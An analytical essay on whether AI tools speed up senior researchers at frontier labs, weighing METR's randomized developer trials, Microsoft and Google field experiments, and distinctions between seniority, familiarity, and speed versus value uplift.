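# How much AI speeds up senior researchers at frontier labs: what studies of experts and newcomers predict

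## The expertise gradient and two predictions for frontier labs

Programmers and researchers do a growing share of their work with AI tools. Some are chat assistants that answer questions and suggest code. Others are agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, running code and tools with limited human input. Since 2023, economists and software-engineering researchers have tried to measure how much these tools raise people's output. Many of their studies find that people with less skill or experience gain more, a pattern we call the expertise gradient.

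Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their senior researchers and engineers are experts by any ordinary standard, so the expertise gradient seems to predict that AI speeds them up only a little, or might even slow them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools on projects they knew well. But lab staff also do research that nobody has done before, in large codebases that keep changing, and spend part of their week on jobs outside their specialty. Someone with fifteen years in machine learning is a newcomer when they first have to build a web page. The same studies could therefore predict small gains or large ones, depending on what "expert" means in them.

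### How firm the gradient is

The pattern also appears outside programming. According to the literature summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), customer-support workers with an AI assistant became 14 to 15% more productive on average, while novices became 34% more productive. In professional writing, most of the time savings went to less skilled writers. In field experiments, software developers produced 26% more on average, and those with short tenure gained more.

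For programming, there is less evidence of an expertise gradient than is often assumed. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, systematically reviewed the literature since 2023 and included 45 papers, 27 of which explicitly study developer productivity. Only six of those 27 discuss how the developer's experience changes the effect of AI, and five of the six point to larger gains for juniors. For seniors, two papers report smaller gains, one reports no significant effect, one a benefit that only experienced developers got, and one a decline in productivity. The reviewers call this a trend without a consensus.

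Even five out of six is generous, because one of the five, the trial by Becker and colleagues, had no junior developers. Its sixteen participants typically had more than a decade in the profession. Their familiarity with the task at hand varied, which is different from seniority.

Two other factors in the review are relevant to labs. Prior experience with AI tools is mostly associated with better results, and lab staff presumably have plenty of it. But harder tasks are associated with smaller gains, and lab staff do a lot of hard work. Wittig and colleagues also found that 71% of the results based on developers' own perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of the objective ones. They treat their statistical tests of that gap as exploratory because several results often came from one paper. The gap still deserves some weight here, since much of what outsiders know about productivity inside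 labs comes from asking the staff.

The kind of task also matters. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sorts experiments by four features of the task: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how far its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs. It counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three. Novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, though some of that gain may come from people pasting in the AI's output unchanged. On complex tasks the evidence is mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, while a senior researcher's main work probably scores high on all four features. The evidence for the gradient is therefore strongest for tasks unlike most of what senior lab staff do.

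### Seniority, familiarity and undocumented knowledge

The word "expertise" runs together three things that studies often fail to separate.

Seniority is general skill and years in the profession, whatever the task. A senior engineer carries it from job to job.

Familiarity is how well a person knows a particular codebase, language or kind of task. It transfers to other work much less well than general experience does. The open-source developers whom Becker and colleagues recruited had both long careers and, on average, five years on the project they were working on. Within that group, the slowdown looked worse on tasks the developers knew well, although the trial was too small to be sure. One developer, who was setting up Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) for the first time, thought AI saved three hours.

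Undocumented knowledge is what people on a project know but never wrote down. Another participant described a line of code that had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility". The model had no access to that information. Such knowledge reduces the speedup from AI in two ways, because people who have it work faster on their own and the model does worse without it. But a new colleague also lacks it, however senior they are.

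Soon after the trial, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* argued that highly experienced developers are exactly the right people to study if the concern is AI progress, since novices contribute little and soon stop being novices. Given these distinctions, the argument seems right about seniority but doesn't extend to familiarity, because senior people keep meeting code and tools they have never seen. In a fast-growing company, they may do so every week. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former engineer's account, reports that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 in his year there, which put him in the top 30% by tenure. Most of his colleagues, however senior, can't have had five years with OpenAI's code.

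### Why a fast baseline leaves less to gain

Familiarity matters so much because a speedup is measured against the person's own unaided speed. The usual measure is the time ratio, which is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without it. A ratio of 0.5 means the person is twice as fast with AI, and 1.19 means the task takes 19% longer.

Suppose a bug takes the maintainer of some code 30 minutes to fix by hand, and takes an equally senior engineer who has never seen the code three hours. With an AI tool, each spends five minutes describing the bug and five minutes waiting, and gets the same fix. The maintainer then needs 15 minutes to check and repair it, and the other engineer needs 50. The maintainer finishes in 25 minutes, or 0.83 of the time it takes by hand, and the other engineer finishes in an hour, a ratio of 0.33. If the fix contains a mistake that adds ten minutes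 for either of them, the maintainer's ratio rises to 1.17, which is slower than working by hand, while the other engineer's rises only to 0.39.

Ratios above 1 require some misjudgment about when AI helps, because a maintainer who foresaw the mistake would not have used the tool. Familiarity also has an opposing effect, since the maintainer in the example checks the fix more than three times as fast as the newcomer and might also describe the bug better. If AI did nearly all the fixing and people only checked, that advantage could cancel or reverse the gradient. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report larger improvements for workers who know the project and judge their own abilities accurately. The gradient therefore depends on how long the work takes by hand compared with how long it takes with AI, and better models could change it.

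### Unfamiliar tasks and novel tasks

People at frontier labs often say that their work is new, which can mean two things with nearly opposite consequences. The task may be unfamiliar, meaning that it is new to the person but well covered by existing knowledge, so the model has probably learned how to do it. Or it may be novel, meaning that it is new to everyone and has little precedent in the model's training data. The grid below gives one invented lab example for each combination of what the person knows and what the model has learned.

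| | Known to the model | Unknown to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the person | An engineer writes yet another data-loading script with a standard library | An engineer repairs an in-house job scheduler whose quirks nobody wrote down |
| Unknown to the person | A researcher who has never done web development builds a dashboard for her results | A researcher invents a training method that nobody has tried |

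AI should speed up the dashboard most, because the researcher is slow at building dashboards and the model was trained on thousands of them. The data-loading script leaves less time to save, because the engineer is already quick at it. Work on the scheduler resembles that of the open-source maintainers, so AI may well slow it down. The effect on the training method is harder to predict, because the researcher has no fast routine for it and the model has few similar examples to draw on.

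The boundaries between the grid's cells are less clear than a table makes them look. A model can read a codebase during the task, so it has at least some access to code that wasn't in its training data, but not to knowledge that only a colleague has. A new hire who has to repair the scheduler is in the same cell as the inventor of the training method, although the repair isn't novel, because a colleague knows the answer. Almost all novel projects also include ordinary work that is familiar to the model. Testing a new training method, for example, involves launching runs, parsing logs and drawing plots. How much AI helps with novel research depends partly on how much of the research consists of such work.

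### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's output, but people who quote a figure for it often mean different things. METR, the research organisation behind the open-source trial, separates three measures in a note on task substitution (METR, 2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds two measures that apply to a whole company.

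- *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times longer the tasks a person did before AI take without it than with it.
- *Speed uplift* is how many times longer the tasks a person now does would have taken without AI. METR calls it uplift on new tasks, and Redwood Research's "current work acceleration" is the same comparison for a company.
- *Value uplift* is how many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they do.
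- *Serial labor acceleration* is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster without AI to match what they achieve with it.
- *Parallel labor acceleration* is the factor by which the company would have to grow, adding people of similar skill and knowledge but without AI, to achieve the same.

A hypothetical week shows how much these measures can differ. A researcher normally spends 40 hours a week on experiments. This week she spends 36 hours on them, without AI, and uses the other four to have an agent build a dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, so her speed uplift is 1.9x. Her team finds the dashboard useful and judges the week 10% more valuable than usual, a value uplift of 1.1x. Now suppose all her colleagues had the same sort of week. Because experiments queue for computing time, working 10% faster without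 AI would have added less than 10% to the value of their work. Staff might have had to work 1.2 times as fast to get the same gain, which would make serial labor acceleration 1.2x. Uplift on old tasks is 1.0x, since AI did not help with the experiments.

METR argues that, under simplifying assumptions, the measures come in a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift

In its worked example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (packaged code changes submitted for review). A document always takes an hour, while AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one. The day yields 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests before AI, and 4 of each afterwards. The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours, an uplift on old tasks of 8/4.8, or 1.67x. The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours, an uplift on new tasks of 3x. If value is the square root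 of documents times pull requests, it rises from 1.79 to 4, or 2.24x. The old-task figure understates this gain because it leaves out the benefit of shifting effort toward work that AI has sped up, and the new-task figure overstates it because it counts that work at the hours it used to take. The gain in value may not fall between the two figures when people misjudge where AI helps them, as participants did in the trial by Becker and colleagues, who believed afterwards that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

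METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR's own staff, including a web interface for watching long agent runs and a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such work has some value, because if AI makes someone less than 25 times faster at a task and they still choose to do it, Kwa points out, the task must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that would take the same time to write by hand. That minimum is very low, though, so someone who fills a week with such tasks can honestly report an enormous speed uplift while producing little of value.

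METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median gain from AI of 3x in speed and, across three questions, median gains of 1.4x to 2x in value. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, so the levels may be too high, but the gap between speed and value is in the direction the theory predicts. Estimates from transcripts may also be too high. METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x from the agent sessions of seven of its technical staff, and the analyst treated these figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

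Serial labor acceleration is the most relevant measure for the speed of AI progress, but it is hard to imagine. A commenter on Redwood Research's post objected that sped-up humans without AI would still write less code than people with agents do, and would spend their time differently. The measure also covers only labor, while research needs computing power for experiments too. Redwood Research's rough model multiplies labor to the power 0.55 by compute to the power 0.45, so a serial labor acceleration of 4x makes research about 2.15 times as fast. The post says these exponents are guesses.

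### The two arguments

The argument that AI speeds up senior researchers only slightly depends on lab staff being similar to the experts in the trials. Each premise is accompanied by the evidence that could support or refute it.

1. Speed uplift shrinks as familiarity rises. Trials that observe the same people on familiar and unfamiliar tasks bear on this, as do company trials that record skill and tenure separately.
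2. Senior lab staff spend most of their hours on work they know well. Surveys and usage records from inside the labs can show whether they do.
3. When they leave familiar ground, they mostly go into novel work, where the model has little to offer. Tests on code without close precedent, and tests of research judgment, are the relevant evidence.
4. Better models have not flattened the gradient. Only trials with recent tools can show this, and they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported that many developers now avoid working without AI even for pay, and considered its newer estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect.

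It follows that speed uplift for senior lab staff is small, and value uplift no larger.

The case for large gains treats them as newcomers for much of the week.

1. AI gives large speedups on unfamiliar tasks that the model knows. The trials that bear on familiarity test this as well, provided they include people who are senior but new to the code.
2. Senior lab staff meet such tasks often. Staff growth and the size of the codebases suggest it, and studies of what lab staff hand to AI can put a number on it.
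3. They can check the results well enough in fields that are not their own. Records of review, rework and later bugs would show whether they can.
4. Finishing these tasks sooner moves the research forward. Measures of value are needed here, because counts of tasks or lines of code go up whether it does or not.

From these premises it follows that both speed uplift and value uplift are large.

In both arguments, AI helps people less with work they know well. The arguments differ on how a senior researcher's hours divide among the cells of the grid. Suppose AI cuts unfamiliar tasks to a fifth of their unaided time and changes nothing else. If such tasks took up 10% of a researcher's hours before AI, uplift on old tasks would be 1.09x, and it could not exceed 1.11x even if AI made those tasks instantaneous. If they took up half, uplift would be 1.67x. This division of hours can be measured,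 but the open-source trial provides very little evidence about it.

A mixed outcome is also possible. If lab staff meet many unfamiliar tasks but most of them are Cadillac tasks, speed uplift will be large and value uplift small, as in the made-up dashboard week. Staff would then report working much faster, but the extra research would be hard to find.

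## METR's two trials of experienced open-source developers

Before 2025, most experiments on AI and programming had one of two weaknesses. Some used artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server, that resemble much of the models' training data. Others observed real work but counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done, because developers can write wordier code or split one change into several. Becker and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in their trial of early 2025. They had developers define tasks from real projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

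### How the early-2025 trial worked

The sixteen developers worked on large public projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, or 59% of its lifetime, and had made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other work that the project needed, and tried to split long tasks into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI on the task. If they could, they were free to choose any AI tool, or none if it seemed unlikely to help. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers generally recorded their screens, and they reported how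 long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for afterwards.

The developers completed 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed tasks. To compare the groups, the researchers fitted this model:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, AI is 1 for AI-allowed tasks and 0 for the rest, and ε is random error. Including the forecast removes much of the variation caused by differences in task size. The time ratio, e to the power β, was 1.19, which is a 19% slowdown. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The plain averages differ by more, 34%, because chance put slightly longer tasks in the AI-allowed group, which the model corrects for.

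The lower end of the interval, 2%, is close to no slowdown, and the interval treats tasks, rather than developers, as the sample. When Becker and colleagues resampled the developers as well, the interval became somewhat wider, so the result is weaker as a claim about maintainers in general than as a claim about these sixteen. Where the researchers could check reported times against screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the length of the video, so poor timekeeping doesn't explain it.

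### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were no more accurate. The 34 economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, predicted 38%.

The developers believed their time ratio with AI was 0.80, but the measured ratio was 1.19, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported a median speed gain of 3x. If they were wrong by the same factor, their real gain would be about 2x. That figure only gives a sense of scale, because there is no particular reason to expect the same factor across tools and people. METR's own staff, who knew about the developers' overestimate, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in that survey.

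The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. The more time they expected AI to save on a task, the smaller the slowdown, and there was no slowdown on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time. So they had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most, but they overestimated how much it would help. The same may be true of lab staff, in which case their views on where AI helps most deserve more trust than the speedup multiples they report.

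Nobody has really explained why the developers failed to notice the slowdown. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, as saying that it does "not fully speak to" the question. One possibility is that people judge their speed partly by effort. Some participants said that working with AI felt easier, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. The screen recordings are compatible with this explanation. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading the output and doing nothing visible on screen. That may be less tiring without being faster.

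Even participants with long experience of language models seem unsure whether AI speeds them up. Burckhardt had early access to OpenAI's models in 2020, and his project took part in the trial. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, he introduces his reflections on the trial with the question "Feeling fast, but working slow?"

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and judged five likely to have contributed. One is the over-optimism just described, which explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. The other four explain why the tool helped so little.

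The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Three quarters read every line of it. In the recordings researchers labelled, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting for it took another 4%. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and did the work by hand.

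The projects were large and complex. One participant felt that a reorganisation of existing code had been too big for the model, which "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Another watched it edit unrelated parts of a long file.

The developers also knew their projects very well, and the models lacked the undocumented knowledge the developers relied on. One participant said of a specialised part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another compared the AI to a new contributor who puts edits in the wrong place.

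These explanations are plausible, but the trial could not isolate most of them. Nearly all the projects were large and all the developers were experienced, so METR relies partly on a comparison with older experiments, which used small projects and found speedups. Those experiments also differed in many other ways.

Some of the five causes are likely to last longer than others. Unreliable output and trouble with big codebases were weaknesses of the models of early 2025, and most of the tasks date from February and March of that year. Even then, METR had preliminary evidence that agents working alone could often get the core of a task right on some of these projects, though they left out documentation or tests and broke style rules. Better models can fix all of these problems. Familiarity is likely to matter for longer, because expert maintainers will still work quickly by hand however good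 the models become.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks within the trial

If familiarity matters, the slowdown should be largest on the kinds of task a developer knows best. METR can check this for the later half of the tasks, because developers rated their previous exposure to that type of task from 1 to 5 before starting each one. A 3 meant they had attempted it once, a 4 meant they had done it several times, and a 5 meant they were experts. Becker and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as high exposure and 1 to 3 as low because this cutoff made the groups roughly equal in size.

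AI slowed the developers down more on the high-exposure tasks. METR charts the two estimates but doesn't discuss their size, and calls the result "moderate evidence".

Even "moderate" may be too strong. About 120 tasks have a rating, which leaves around 30 for each combination of high or low exposure with AI allowed or disallowed. If these tasks were as variable as the rest, the time ratio on familiar tasks would have to be about 1.55 times the ratio on unfamiliar ones for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Ratios of 1.40 and 0.90, for example, would barely meet that threshold. METR warns that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups, and describes its whole analysis of causes as speculative. With 21 explanations examined, some were bound to appear supported by chance.

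The same developers did both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but the statistical model pools everyone's tasks instead of comparing each developer only with themselves. Some of the difference in AI's effect between familiar and unfamiliar tasks could therefore come from developers who rated most of their work as familiar and happened to gain less from AI.

A related result is hard to use because METR's description of it is inconsistent. Developers also rated from 1 to 3 how much they would need to look things up for a task, where 3 meant that they could do it entirely from memory. METR reports a larger slowdown on tasks that needed little looking up, which would fit the gradient. But its description of how it grouped the answers treats a 3 as a high need for outside resources, which reverses the scale. This may just be a slip in the text. If METR really grouped the tasks that way, the result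 would count against the gradient.

The developers' notes and interviews do fit this. One had never written a certain kind of front-end test and got a working one from Cursor on the third attempt. Another asked Cursor how the project tested a particular feature, and it found a helper function in his own codebase that he hadn't known existed.

All these tasks were still in the developer's own project. "Unfamiliar" meant an unfamiliar kind of task in a codebase the developer had known for years, so the trial never observed experienced engineers working in code that was new to them, which is the case that matters most for labs. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with substantial speedups in unfamiliar codebases and on small new projects. This is a fair warning against overgeneralising, but it is not evidence for such speedups, because the results are equally consistent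 with modest ones.

### The machine-learning projects

At least four of the projects were machine-learning libraries, which are closer to lab work than a compiler is. The most relevant is gpt-neox, a library for training large language models built by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The others were Hugging Face's transformers, scikit-learn and the language-processing library flair. One developer worked on each, and together they completed 40 of the 246 tasks, with the transformers developer completing only two. An average over 40 tasks would be too imprecise to show whether AI affected machine-learning work differently.

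The Decoder (2025) reports that Quentin Anthony, whose work, according to Engineering Enablement, involves training AI models, cut his time by 38% with AI. He was one of four participants who got faster. He thinks people treat language models as a "magic bullet" and spend too long trying to get a solution from them because one always seems close. He doesn't think the other participants lacked skill.

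He may well be right, but his own result is weak evidence for it. The average participant completed about 15 tasks, and no one completed more than 28. With so few tasks each, even if AI had slowed all sixteen developers by exactly 19%, chance alone would have made four or five of them look faster with AI, and the luckiest would typically have appeared to save around 30% of his time. The actual results were close to this. The trial therefore can't show that Anthony, or people who train models, benefit more than other maintainers.

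### How a lab differs from the trial

The 19% figure comes from a specific combination of people, projects and tools. Almost every part of that combination is different at a frontier lab, though not all the differences would make AI more useful.

The clearest difference between the trial participants and researchers at frontier labs is tenure. Few people at a fast-growing lab have worked on its code long enough to know it as well as the participants knew theirs, so the gains from AI should be larger at labs.

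Lower quality standards probably also let AI save more time on much research code than it did on the open-source projects. Those projects had strict rules on style, tests and documentation, and every participant claimed to submit only high-quality work. A script that analyses one experiment and is then deleted doesn't need to meet such standards, so a researcher can accept AI output that a maintainer would have to clean up. But a hidden mistake in code that controls an expensive training run could waste far more than the time AI saved, so careful engineers will check that code at least as thoroughly as the maintainers checked theirs.

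It's harder to say how task length affects the result. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average, and participants described them as smaller than their usual work. The trial also left out code review and design discussions. Short, well-defined tasks are easier for a model, but experts also do them fastest. An agent could save more time on longer tasks if it kept working toward the goal, which the models of early 2025 often failed to do.

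The difference people raise most often is experience with the tools, since only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before and lab staff surely have far more practice. But within the trial, practice made no visible difference for the first 50 hours, and the slowdown stayed about the same when the researchers left out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks. They initially had only one developer with more than 50 hours, whom AI seemed to speed up by roughly 25%. A second developer later reported that he had misstated his experience and also belonged in that group. Adding his tasks brought the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero. More practice probably helps, but this trial provides very little evidence of that.

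Undocumented knowledge can make AI either less or more helpful at a lab than it was in the trial. The trial's projects were public, but a lab's code is mostly private, so an outside model can't have learned it in training and is less helpful. But recent hires also start without that knowledge. The people at a lab who most resemble the trial's participants are those who built a system years ago and still maintain it.

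On balance, the differences suggest that AI would have helped lab staff more than it helped these maintainers, even in early 2025. The trial cannot show how much more.

### The late-2025 trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and more developers. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers by then. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Half of the participants had at least ten years of experience. METR again randomized each task after the developer had described it, but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

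METR estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (a time ratio of 0.82), with an interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction (a ratio of 0.96), with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

The returning developers' time ratio was about 31% lower than the original sixteen developers' ratio of 1.19, with a rough interval of 5% to 50% for the reduction. This is some evidence that better tools turned a slowdown into a speedup, even for people who knew their projects well. The comparison is imperfect, because six of the original developers did not take part and those who did worked on different tasks.

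The new recruits had a smaller estimated gain than the returning developers, even though the recruits' projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where AI should help more if the expertise gradient is real. Chance could easily have produced this ordering even if it is, because the difference between the estimates is only about as large as its standard error. The data are consistent with a ratio for the returning developers anywhere from 37% below the new recruits' ratio to 16% above it.

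A more precise result wouldn't show how familiarity with the code changes AI's effect on speed either, because a small project isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. Someone who started a project last year and wrote most of it may know it better than a maintainer knows a million lines written by hundreds of people. In its announcement, METR describes the new recruits' projects as less mature but doesn't compare how well the two groups knew their code. The returning developers had also done this kind of trial before and may have become better at using AI since. To isolate the effect of familiarity, METR would have to compare people with high and low familiarity in similar projects, using the same tools.

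### Who and what the late-2025 trial missed

METR considers the new data unreliable for estimating how much AI speeds developers up, mainly because developers are increasingly reluctant to work without it.

More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, and some never joined, so the trial was missing those who expected AI to help them most. The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse, because the higher rate may have been enough to compensate someone who would lose hours by giving up AI, while the lower rate was not.

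Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

Omissions like these can change the result a lot. A developer might have eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 10% less time with it, plus two tasks that AI cuts from twenty hours each to two. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a time ratio of 0.33. If he submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will measure a ratio of 0.90.

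The long tasks may not deserve to count in full, though. If the developer would never have spent twenty hours on them, they are Cadillac tasks, and including them raises speed uplift much more than value uplift. METR similarly notes that differences in time may not reflect differences in value, because some participants said they now choose different kinds of work to suit the agents.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of his AI-disallowed tasks. If developers mainly abandon the tasks that turn out to be hard without AI, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks will be quicker on average, and AI will look less useful than it is. This problem was small in the early-2025 trial, where developers left seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed tasks unfinished.

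Timekeeping became harder as well. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. AI could look slow or fast on the same work, depending on whether they counted the waiting time. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed too, for instance in how many tests people wrote, which comparing hours doesn't measure.

For these reasons METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound, but only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. Their absence may matter more for predicting the speedup at labs. Researchers at a company that builds coding agents are likely to be among the heaviest users, so they probably resemble the developers who stayed away more than those who took part.

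In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate how much the missing data matter. TFD reanalysed the public data and found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The highest estimate for any single developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their time savings were towards the upper end of those observed in the trial. With these assumptions, the adjusted reduction was 20%.

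TFD presents that figure as a rough heuristic, and it should carry little weight. The one-hour cutoff came from trying thresholds that would show a bigger difference, and the analysis doesn't estimate uncertainty. Above all, the adjustment assumes that the missing tasks are similar to the best of the observed ones, but the developer with the twenty-hour tasks described savings of 90%. The answer depends almost entirely on these unmeasured tasks. If the missing half took 0.3 times as long with AI, the average ratio (taken on a log scale, as in METR's model) would fall from 0.94 to about 0.53.

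The comparison between tasks is more informative. In both trials, AI did better on tasks where developers expected it to save more time. This supports METR's interpretation, because developers who withhold the tasks they most want AI for are probably withholding tasks where it does help.

METR does not appear to have published another trial of this kind since. It has discussed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and randomizing developers instead of tasks. Randomizing developers would remove their reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might decline to take part because they could end up working entirely without AI. METR could also assign everyone fixed tasks, which would prevent developers from choosing what to submit. But many would then be working in code they had never seen, so the result would be closer to the situation of a senior engineer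 in their first months at a lab than to that of maintainers working on their own projects.

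## Trials that separate seniority from familiarity

METR's trials don't establish how much AI helps a senior engineer who is new to the code. An ideal trial would recruit people of different seniority, give each person some code they know and some they don't, and randomize whether they can use AI with each. Nobody seems to have run one, but several experiments each provide part of the answer.

### Job level and tenure at Microsoft

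*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested code as developers typed.

Each company offered Copilot to a random group of developers first. Many ignored the offer (at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the group signed up in the first two weeks), so the researchers estimated the effect on those who started using Copilot because of the offer. These developers completed 26% more pull requests a week, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. An earlier laboratory exercise with the same tool found a much larger gain. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues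 (2023) had developers write a small web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. If all of a developer's work sped up by that much, their output would more than double.

Cui and colleagues also knew each Microsoft developer's start date and job level. Tenure stands in for familiarity with the company's code and tools, and job level for seniority. The table gives the estimated increase in output for each group.

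| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds (attempts to compile the code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tenure | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Long tenure | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Junior level | 40% | 21% | 29% |
| Senior level | 7% | 16% | 13% |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. For pull requests, the p-value is 0.21 for the tenure gap and 0.13 for the level gap, and a rough interval for the tenure gap runs from 67 points in favour of recent hires to 15 points in favour of veterans. The tenure gap is fairly wide on all three measures, while the level gap nearly disappears for commits. This is only a slight hint that familiarity matters more than seniority, because all three measures come from the same people.

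Cui and colleagues report the splits by level and by tenure separately, and recent hires are presumably more often junior, so either gap could produce the other. Suppose Copilot raises output by 39% for every recent hire and 13% for every veteran, whatever their level. If 80% of juniors and 15% of seniors are recent hires, juniors would gain 34% on average and seniors 17%, even though level has no effect. Senior people with short tenure most resemble a new senior hire at a lab, but there is no separate estimate for them.

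If tenure determines how much AI helps, most lab staff should be grouped with the recent hires. The two Microsoft groups were split at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. The former OpenAI engineer said he was in the top 30% by tenure after one year, so at least 70% of his colleagues would have counted as short-tenure at Microsoft. But the Microsoft gains were measured with a tool that predates agents, so only the direction of the gap between the groups is likely to carry over, not the size of the gains.

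### Unfamiliar code inside Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task in code that was new to them. Of all these experiments, this one had the setting most like a frontier lab's own infrastructure, because the engineers worked in Google's single shared repository with its in-house build and test tools. All had been at the company for at least a year and were proficient in C++, the language of the task.

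The engineers started from ten files with 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logs messages from a fictional product to Google's internal storage. They also had to change data structures, build files and tests, and the task was complete when all tests passed. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, used three AI features, none of which was an agent: code completion, a paste function that adapts code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting an edit in plain English.

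Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114 (p = 0.038). After adjusting for job level, daily hours of coding and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time by 21%. The interval around that estimate runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so a small slowdown is possible.

The researchers expected senior engineers to gain more and suggest in their discussion that this may have happened, but there is almost no evidence for it. The estimate leaned in that direction with a p-value of 0.706, and they rejected the hypothesis. Judging from the published spread of times and job levels, the data are compatible with each step up in level lowering AI's time ratio by about 30% or raising it by about 25%. The study therefore shows no sign that senior engineers gain less on unfamiliar code, but it could have detected only a very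 large difference between levels.

The difference between the Microsoft and Google results may still reflect familiarity. Microsoft's developers each did their own usual work, and the seniors probably knew more of the code they touched. At Google, everyone did the same unfamiliar task. If familiarity explains why gains vary with seniority, juniors should gain more than seniors at Microsoft but not at Google. The point estimates fit this pattern, but both are too noisy to be strong evidence.

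Paradis and colleagues could have tested familiarity more directly. The engineers rated their own expertise in data logging at Google on a four-point scale from learner to expert. The researchers controlled for this rating but didn't report whether AI helped the learners more. The rating also didn't predict how long the engineers took, which is odd if familiarity matters. A four-point self-rating is a crude measure, and the researchers suggest that their sample may have been too uniform to show an effect.

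The contrast with METR's first trial is clearer. The time ratio at Google was about a third lower than the 1.19 that Becker and colleagues measured among maintainers, with a rough interval of 10% to 52% for the difference. The maintainers had the newer tools, so better AI at Google is unlikely to explain the gap. Familiarity could well explain it, and within METR's trial the slowdown also looked worse on familiar kinds of task. But the Google task was a prepared exercise with a clear end point and no reviewer to satisfy, and AI may do better on such tasks.

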